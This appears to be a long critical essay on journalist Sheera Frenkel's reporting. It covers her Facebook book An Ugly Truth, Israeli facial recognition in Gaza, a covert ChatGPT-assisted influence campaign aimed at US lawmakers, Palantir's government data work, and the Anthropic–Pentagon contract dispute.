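Cecilia Kang, one of the other four reporters on the 2018 article, joined The New York Times from The Washington Post in 2015. Tech Newsday's *Book Reveals How Facebook Fuels Hate Groups, Disinformation* (2021) describes her as covering technology and regulatory policy from Washington. Frenkel was covering cybersecurity from California. They may have divided the book along the same lines, with Frenkel reporting more on the security team and Kang more on the lobbyists and regulators. Frenkel worked on the book late at night, after putting her children to bed, and during two months of leave. It came out in July 2021.

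J. reported that Frenkel and Kang had interviewed "more than 400 former and current Facebook employees". The number is plausible, but the interviewees can't all have been employees, because the Publishers Weekly review of *An Ugly Truth* also mentions investors, regulators and lawmakers. Another review quoted by Little, Brown cites more than 1,000 hours of interviews with hundreds of people, which would average two and a half hours each for 400 people.

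The title comes from a memo that Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, wrote to colleagues in 2016. Brannon quotes the key passage, in which Bosworth called it "the ugly truth" that Facebook's faith in connecting people led it to treat any growth in those connections as good in practice, even if someone dies in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to start a debate and had never agreed with it. The memo memorably states the attitude that the book describes, but it is therefore weak evidence that Facebook's leaders held it.

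*An Ugly Truth* argues that Facebook's harms followed from how the company was built to grow. When Frenkel and Kang spoke on PBA, a public television station, the host said they had concluded that the company's missteps of the previous five years were "an inevitability". The book is more careful, calling the conflict between connecting people and profiting from them "possibly irreconcilable" in a line that Casey Newton quoted in Platformer.

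### Cambridge Analytica and the engineers

The thesis best fits the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. *An Ugly Truth* traces the leak to 2010, when Zuckerberg announced Open Graph, a program that gave outside apps access to users' personal details. Facebook benefited because people spent longer on the site. It had one employee checking that partners used the data responsibly for every ten who recruited partners and set them up.

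In 2012 Sandy Parakilas, a manager who worked on Open Graph, warned executives that the program had probably created a black market in user data. When he suggested an investigation, one of them asked, "Do you really want to see what you'll find?" Zuckerberg decided in 2014 to close the program because it wasn't producing the engagement he wanted, not because of the warning. Before it shut, an academic named Aleksandr Kogan used it to run a personality quiz that nearly 300,000 people took. The program also let him collect data on their friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules. Facebook learned of this from The Guardian in December 2015 and ordered the firm to delete the data, but no one checked that it had.

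Facebook gave away data to grow, put few people on oversight and dismissed a specific warning, all of which fits the thesis. But the same chapter contains a careless error. In retelling a story that Sandberg liked to tell about Facebook and the Arab Spring, it says Egypt's revolution spread to Tunisia. Tunisia's revolution came first, and Frenkel must have known this because she was reporting from the region at the time.

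The book also describes Facebook employees spying on users. According to Newshub's *Facebook employees accessed user data to check up on women* (2021), the company fired 52 people for this between January 2014 and August 2015, and some 16,000 employees had access to user data in 2015. Most offenders were men looking up women they were interested in. Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users* reported that one engineer used the data to track a woman to her new hotel after they had argued on holiday in Europe. Stamos warned that hundreds of others might have gone unnoticed.

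The 52 fired employees were about one in 300 of those with access. Stamos's "hundreds" is an estimate, since no one had counted. Facebook did not dispute the firings. Its spokesperson said that it had fired every employee it found abusing data and had tightened its controls since 2015. That would not address abusers it never found. According to the book, Zuckerberg was upset by the abuse and asked why no one had thought to restrict access, though he had designed the system himself and refused to change it as the company grew. The open system did help engineers build products, but if Facebook could tighten it in 2015, the earlier abuse was hardly inevitable.

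### The Russia findings, retold

The book gives more detail on the Russia story and distinguishes two operations that readers of the 2018 article could easily confuse. The GRU, the military agency behind Fancy Bear, spread stolen emails. The Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, published 80,000 posts and bought 3,300 ads. Facebook detected the GRU's activity in March 2016, and Stamos's team reported it to the FBI, which never replied. Facebook found the Internet Research Agency's operation only in 2017, after a senator raised the matter.

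The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Zuckerberg and Sandberg learned of the Russian activity nine months after the security team first detected it. The book helps to explain the delay. Some of Facebook's security analysts thought a private company had no duty to publish intelligence, and that the US government was probably watching the same accounts. Others thought silence was helping the Russians. Facebook had no rule against foreign groups posing as Americans, so it banned DCLeaks, a page that distributed stolen emails, only when an analyst noticed that the documents contained personal information. An executive later recalled a feeling among those at the December meeting that "you can't disclose what you don't know".

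Growth explains little of this. Newton, who recommends the book and praises its detail on the Russia investigation, argues that most of the operation would still have been possible if Facebook had switched off its ads in 2015 and become a non-profit. He is largely right, although Facebook had underinvested in security and a less profit-driven company might have spent more. The people in the story were mainly worried about legal liability, Republican anger and whose job it was to speak, and a non-profit network of the same size could have had the same problems.

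### Reception

Publishers Weekly called the book "a paragon of investigative journalism". The Washington Free Beacon's *Connection Failure* complained that the authors blame Zuckerberg and Sandberg for everything from misinformation to a lack of regulation, beginning with unflattering photographs of them on the cover. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet that the 2018 article had named for its attacks on Freedom from Facebook. Its objection still has merit, because a book about harms built into a company's design should not depend so heavily on the failings of two people. This is less of a problem at Facebook than it would be elsewhere, since Zuckerberg controlled about 60 per cent of the voting shares and could change the design.

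Facebook dismissed *An Ugly Truth* as one of 367 books about the company. Frenkel told J. that Facebook employees considered the number inflated. Even if correct, the number has no bearing on the book's accuracy. Facebook's lawyers later wrote to the producers of a planned television series based on the book, threatening legal action over any false statements. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, said that Facebook had presented no evidence to rebut the reporting. Lawfare has since listed the book among the better ones about the company.

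### The Haugen documents

A better test came that autumn, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, first through The Wall Street Journal. The Journal wrote at the start of its series that Facebook knew "in acute detail" about the flaws in its platforms and had repeatedly failed to fix them. hidde.blog cites this passage alongside the book as evidence of the same inaction. Frenkel told Jewish Insider it was "incredibly satisfying to see the receipts" for what her sources had been saying for years.

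She described documents in which employees gave the company five options for reducing misinformation. They ranged from the first, which would do the least good and reduce engagement the least, to the fifth, which would do the most good but also reduce engagement the most. Engagement means the clicks, comments and shares that keep people on the site. She said Facebook rejected the effective options because they were bad for business. Written records of such choices are stronger evidence than interviews because no one can have revised them in hindsight.

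The documents also let outsiders check Facebook's public claims. Barrett (2024), in *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, recalls Zuckerberg telling Congress in March 2021 that automated systems found more than 95 per cent of the hate speech that Facebook took down. According to an internal estimate in Haugen's documents, the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of what Facebook removed and the second is a share of all the hate speech on the platform, but the first alone gives the wrong impression of how well the company's filters worked.

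Zuckerberg told investors that October that critics were trying to "selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture" of the company. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the coverage. The best-known finding was that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image worse for one in three teenage girls who already had body image problems. Facebook pointed out that on 11 of the 12 issues in the same research, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Haugen also chose what to copy, and many of the papers came from researchers whose job was to look for problems.

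The objection is much weaker against the five options. Other documents might show that Facebook sometimes accepted a loss of engagement, but they would not change what it decided in the cases Frenkel described. The papers also have little bearing on who knew about Russian hackers in 2016, so the book still depends on its interviews for that. And they count against the word "inevitability", because Facebook's employees had worked out remedies and proposed them to managers who could have approved them.

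## Reporting on artificial intelligence, surveillance and war

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Frenkel had been away from the region for eight years and was covering social media companies from California. After the attack, she returned to reporting on the region. In *Israelis Are Angry at Netanyahu, but Chances of His Ouster Are Slim*, she judged that public anger would probably not bring down the prime minister, who was still in office two years later. *Israelis Abandon Political Left Over Security Concerns After Oct. 7* described Maya Mizrachi, 25, grimacing at eight people who were calling for peace outside the military headquarters in Tel Aviv. A year earlier, Mizrachi had protested beside them with a sign against the occupation of the West Bank.

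The New York Times won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting for its coverage of the attack and the war. The citation credits the staff without naming Frenkel or any other reporter.

### Facial recognition in Gaza

Frenkel (2024), in *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, reported that the Israeli army had used facial recognition to pick out hundreds of Palestinians. One was the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who was walking along Gaza's main road on 19 November 2023 with his three-year-old son in his arms when soldiers at a checkpoint told him to step out of the crowd. Half an hour later they called his name, blindfolded him and led him away for interrogation. Three Israeli intelligence officials told Frenkel that cameras had scanned his face and a program had matched it to a list of wanted people.

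The army first used the system to look for Israeli hostages, then increasingly to look for members of Hamas. Military intelligence ran it with software from the Israeli company Corsight, but the software had trouble with grainy footage and partly covered faces. Officers therefore also uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos, the free photo storage service, and used its search to find the same faces in other images. They kept using Corsight's software because they could customise it.

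Corsight declined to comment. A Google spokesman said that Google Photos "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This is accurate but doesn't contradict the officers' account. They supplied the names and needed Google only to match the faces, a function a parent can also use to find every picture of a child.

Frenkel called the program "previously undisclosed", which is a little too strong, because the UN's humanitarian office had reported on 23 November that displaced people had to "undergo what appears to be a facial recognition scan", according to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Frenkel added who ran the system, whose software it used and what happened after a match. Four officers said the program used Corsight's software and three said it used Google Photos, about as many confirmations as she had wanted in Cairo. Three of her sources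 said they were talking because they thought the program wasted time and resources, so they had some reason to emphasize its failures.

It is unclear how often the system failed. One officer said that it had wrongly flagged civilians as Hamas militants but gave no rate. In an interview for Marketplace's *Facial recognition part of Israel’s arsenal in Gaza war* (2024), Frenkel put the error rate of such software in general at 1 to 10 per cent. Even a system that wrongly matches only 1 per cent of the people who are not on its list would produce about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 people passing through a checkpoint, possibly more than the number of real suspects among them.

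The software identified Abu Toha correctly, but the list of people to search for was wrong to include him. Frenkel told Marketplace that nothing linked him to Hamas except that someone had named him in a single interrogation. The army asked prisoners to name Hamas members from their communities and then searched for those people.

In the interview, Frenkel criticized the army's use of Corsight. She had repeatedly asked why the army kept using it if it was not always accurate, and was told it was "good enough". She said you would expect an army detaining so many people to want the greatest accuracy possible. She also objected that Palestinians had not consented to being scanned, since they were walking down the only road the army had called safe and nobody told them about the cameras. She contrasted this with the West Bank, where people know that fixed cameras scan them at checkpoints. People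 there are better informed, but someone who must pass a checkpoint to get home hasn't consented to the scan either.

### The campaign aimed at Congress

In June 2024 Frenkel reported from Tel Aviv that the Israeli government had secretly paid for an influence campaign aimed at American lawmakers. According to her article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), the campaign began in the first weeks of the war. Dozens of Israeli technology start-ups received messages inviting them to urgent meetings where they could become "digital soldiers". The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad, then set aside about $2 million and hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv.

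Stoic ran hundreds of fake accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that posed as American students, worried citizens and constituents. It used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write many of the posts. The accounts urged more than a dozen members of Congress to keep funding Israel's military. Many of the targets were Black Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. Stoic also set up three fake news sites, which rewrote articles from CNN and The Wall Street Journal to favour Israel. Fake Reddit accounts posted links to these sites.

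Most of the deception was about who was speaking. An American student may well hold the opinions Stoic posted, and a lawmaker who hears them from hundreds of constituents has reason to listen. The campaign counts as disinformation because those constituents didn't exist, whether or not a given post was true.

FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, had identified the network of accounts in March, and Meta and OpenAI both traced it to Stoic in the week before Frenkel's article. Frenkel identified the client and the budget. Four current and former members of the ministry confirmed its role, and she saw documents, including a message that stated the budget. Haaretz reported the operation on the same day as Frenkel, according to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*.

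The ministry denied any involvement and any connection with Stoic, which did not respond. This unsupported denial is less convincing than a written budget and the accounts of four insiders. Huo (2024) reported in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* that the minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of "slander against IDF soldiers and the State of Israel". Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an Israeli investigation in response to the report.

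Citing social media experts, Frenkel also called this the first documented case of Israel's government organising a campaign to influence the US government. But Huo pointed out that in 2009 an Israeli official told a newspaper that the Foreign Ministry was hiring people to post messages online without saying whom they worked for. The official gave influencing Americans as an example. Frenkel's claim is true only if it refers to influencing lawmakers, not the American public.

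The network also did work that the ministry had no obvious reason to buy. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), some accounts praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, in Hebrew, and in May 2024 the network began attacking India's ruling party. Stoic was probably using the same accounts for several clients, in which case the ministry was not behind everything Meta and OpenAI found.

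### How much effect it had

The campaign seems to have persuaded almost nobody. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across the three platforms, but many may have been automated accounts. Even if all of them were real people, Stoic's budget would work out to about $50 per follower.

Meta's own count was much lower. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group that the company removed. About 500 accounts followed the pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The campaign also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users often replied that its comments were propaganda.

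OpenAI rated the operation's impact 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, meaning it posted on several platforms but there was no evidence that outsiders spread its material significantly. The operation's YouTube channel for Canada had one video and no views. Fake accounts replied to one another's posts, sometimes using the same profile picture. When Representative Ritchie Torres posted about fire safety, one fake account replied, "Hamas is perpetrating the conflict." These details don't measure what lawmakers thought, but that reply seems unlikely to have changed a vote.

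ChatGPT made the posts easier to write, but Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told public radio, in a story carried by WFDD, that such operations still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI did not help Stoic to hide, either. Meta looks for the behaviour of fake accounts rather than particular content, so its systems had been disabling many of Stoic's accounts before investigators knew who ran them. Franklin and colleagues reported seeing no new AI tactics that would hinder this work.

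That conclusion has two weaknesses. It concerned the AI tools of early 2024, whose prose Frenkel found stilted, and today's models write far more naturally. Platforms can also report only the campaigns they catch, and clumsy ones are the easiest to catch. Reporters now have fewer of these reports. Meta published them every quarter in 2024, but combined two quarters in December 2025 and called the next report semiannual.

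In September 2025 Israel hired Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager, and Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes a multimillion-dollar effort to change how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini portray the country. This could matter more than Stoic's comments did, since people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer, while they tend to ignore a stranger's reply under a post about fire safety.

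### Wartime experiments and Palantir

Frenkel returned to covering the Israeli military in April 2025. In *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, Frenkel and Odenheimer (2025) reported that Israel had developed new AI tools to gain an advantage in the war, and that the tools sometimes had fatal consequences.

A month later she turned to surveillance in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to share data with one another. In *Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans*, Frenkel and Krolik (2025) reported that officials were quietly acquiring the means to do it, mainly from Palantir, a company whose software organises and analyses large data sets. At least four agencies had its Foundry program. Six government officials and Palantir employees said that the company was also talking to the Social Security Administration and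 the Internal Revenue Service. The Jackpot's *Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans* quotes a line saying that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had driven the choice of Palantir.

Public records showed that Palantir had received more than $113 million from the federal government since Trump took office. That sum is a poor measure of the data project because it includes payments under older contracts and new work for the Pentagon. The headline is also stronger than the evidence, as was the headline about the Gaza blockade document in 2010. Officials told the reporters that wide use of Foundry would make it easy to merge information from different agencies, but they did not say that anyone had merged it. The New Republic's *Trump Taps Palantir to Create Master Database on Every American* went further, describing a list that Trump "might compile" as one that Palantir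 was to create.

Palantir declined to comment for the article and pointed to its blog on how it handles data. It later publicly disputed the report. The White House referred the reporters to Trump's order, which aimed to "eliminate information silos". Thirteen former employees had signed a letter urging the company to stop this work. One of them, Linda Xia, said the problem was how the administration meant to use the technology, not the technology itself. Several current and former employees made a similar point in the company's defence, saying that any decision about a merged database was Trump's. The decision was his, but Foundry would remove an obstacle to carrying it out, since merging records kept in separate, incompatible systems was slow and expensive.

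### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Palantir was also involved in the dispute Frenkel covered in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had linked its technology to Palantir's systems, which made it the only AI company whose models the Pentagon could use on classified networks. By March the military was using the models to analyse intelligence and satellite images in its war with Iran.

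Frenkel, Cade Metz and Julian Barnes wrote *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart* (2026) for The New York Times, which interviewed a dozen people from several companies and agencies for the article. On 9 March, Frenkel explained the dispute on The Daily, the newspaper's podcast.

In The Daily's episode *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* (2026), Frenkel traced the dispute to 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo putting AI at the centre of the military's plans. The AI companies then needed new contracts, and Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" and thought a private company should not set limits for the military. Relations worsened when news reports linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Hegseth learned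 that an Anthropic employee had been asking whether the reports were true.

Frenkel gave three reasons for Anthropic's position, only one of which was about safety. The company doubted that AI was ready, since an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent could kill people when AI chooses targets. It also feared a public relations disaster if Claude picked the wrong target. Finally, it risked losing engineers who disliked military work and whom rivals would pay tens of millions of dollars to hire.

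Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February and made two threats that Frenkel called "pretty opposed to one another". He could declare the company a supply-chain risk, too dangerous for the military or its contractors to use, or invoke the Defense Production Act on the grounds that the company was too important to be allowed to refuse. Thirteen minutes after the deadline, he declared it a supply-chain risk. Metz (2026) explained in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that the government usually applies this label only to firms with ties to China's government.

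That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but would build its limits into its software. Frenkel reported the objection of Anthropic's employees, who said that a company can rewrite such safeguards the next day, perhaps because the Pentagon tells it to. The contract language that Anthropic wanted would have been harder to change. But Metz quoted a law professor, Alan Rozenshtein, who said that a company may not be able to tell when the government has broken such a term, and that its only remedies are to cancel the service and sue for damages. OpenAI amended its contract three days after announcing it to bar intentional domestic surveillance. During the episode the host disclosed that The New York Times was suing OpenAI.

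The podcast leaves out the dispute that finally ended the talks. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises the newspaper's article, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wanted to use Claude on commercial data about Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered its technology for classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but demanded a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use it on the commercial data. The Pentagon refused. Michael told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that domestic surveillance was "not our business" and that the suggestion was "crazy". His reply answers the charge that the Pentagon wanted to police Americans, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed the data.

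The deadline also probably didn't decide much. According to The Decoder, Trump posted his order for agencies to drop Anthropic at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, and had told Hegseth that morning that the text was ready. Listeners to the podcast could easily conclude that the order came after the deadline. Michael already had a framework with OpenAI by then, which Frenkel, Metz and Barnes called "an ace up his sleeve" in a passage that the blogger thezvi quoted in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet the two sides may have been close to an agreement. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here", according to a court filing that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes.

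Frenkel said the fight was really about the future of warfare and who decides what is safe. The technologists she had spoken to imagined wars with no soldiers on the battlefield, where people at distant bases direct fleets of drones against each other. She called this attractive or frightening, depending on how much science fiction you have read. She said the companies and the Pentagon all regard it as "inevitable" and are working to bring it about. Anthropic's position supports her claim, since the company had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable and objected only to using them too early. But the companies' agreement about where the technology is going doesn't determine how the law will limit it, and the experts Metz interviewed wanted Congress to decide that.

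She also thought that Anthropic was winning the contest for public opinion and engineers, as its Claude app had reached the top of the app store for the first time. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September.

Lawfare explained that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

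### Her own remarks about AI

In 2019, a few months after she covered the wave of antisemitic posts that followed the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, Frenkel told the Jewish Journal that it was "hard to train an automated program, or AI, to accurately identify hate speech". She said that much of it depends on a particular language and culture, and that people who want to post it use coded words or symbols. She thought the companies needed more people looking for it. Haugen later released Facebook's own estimate that it acted on only a small share of hate speech, which suggests that Frenkel was right about the filters of the time.

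Those filters mostly learned from labelled examples, so a new code word could get past them. Current language models can apply a written rule and take the surrounding conversation into account, which addresses much of the problem she described. People can still invent new codes, and the companies still have to decide what to ban.

On The Daily seven years later, she described an AI system that sorts through intercepted messages and phone calls and identifies the most important one for the military. She said this was "exactly what AI is really good at". Her earlier warning applies here too, because people who expect an army to be listening also speak in code. She gave no figures for how often the military's systems misinterpret them.
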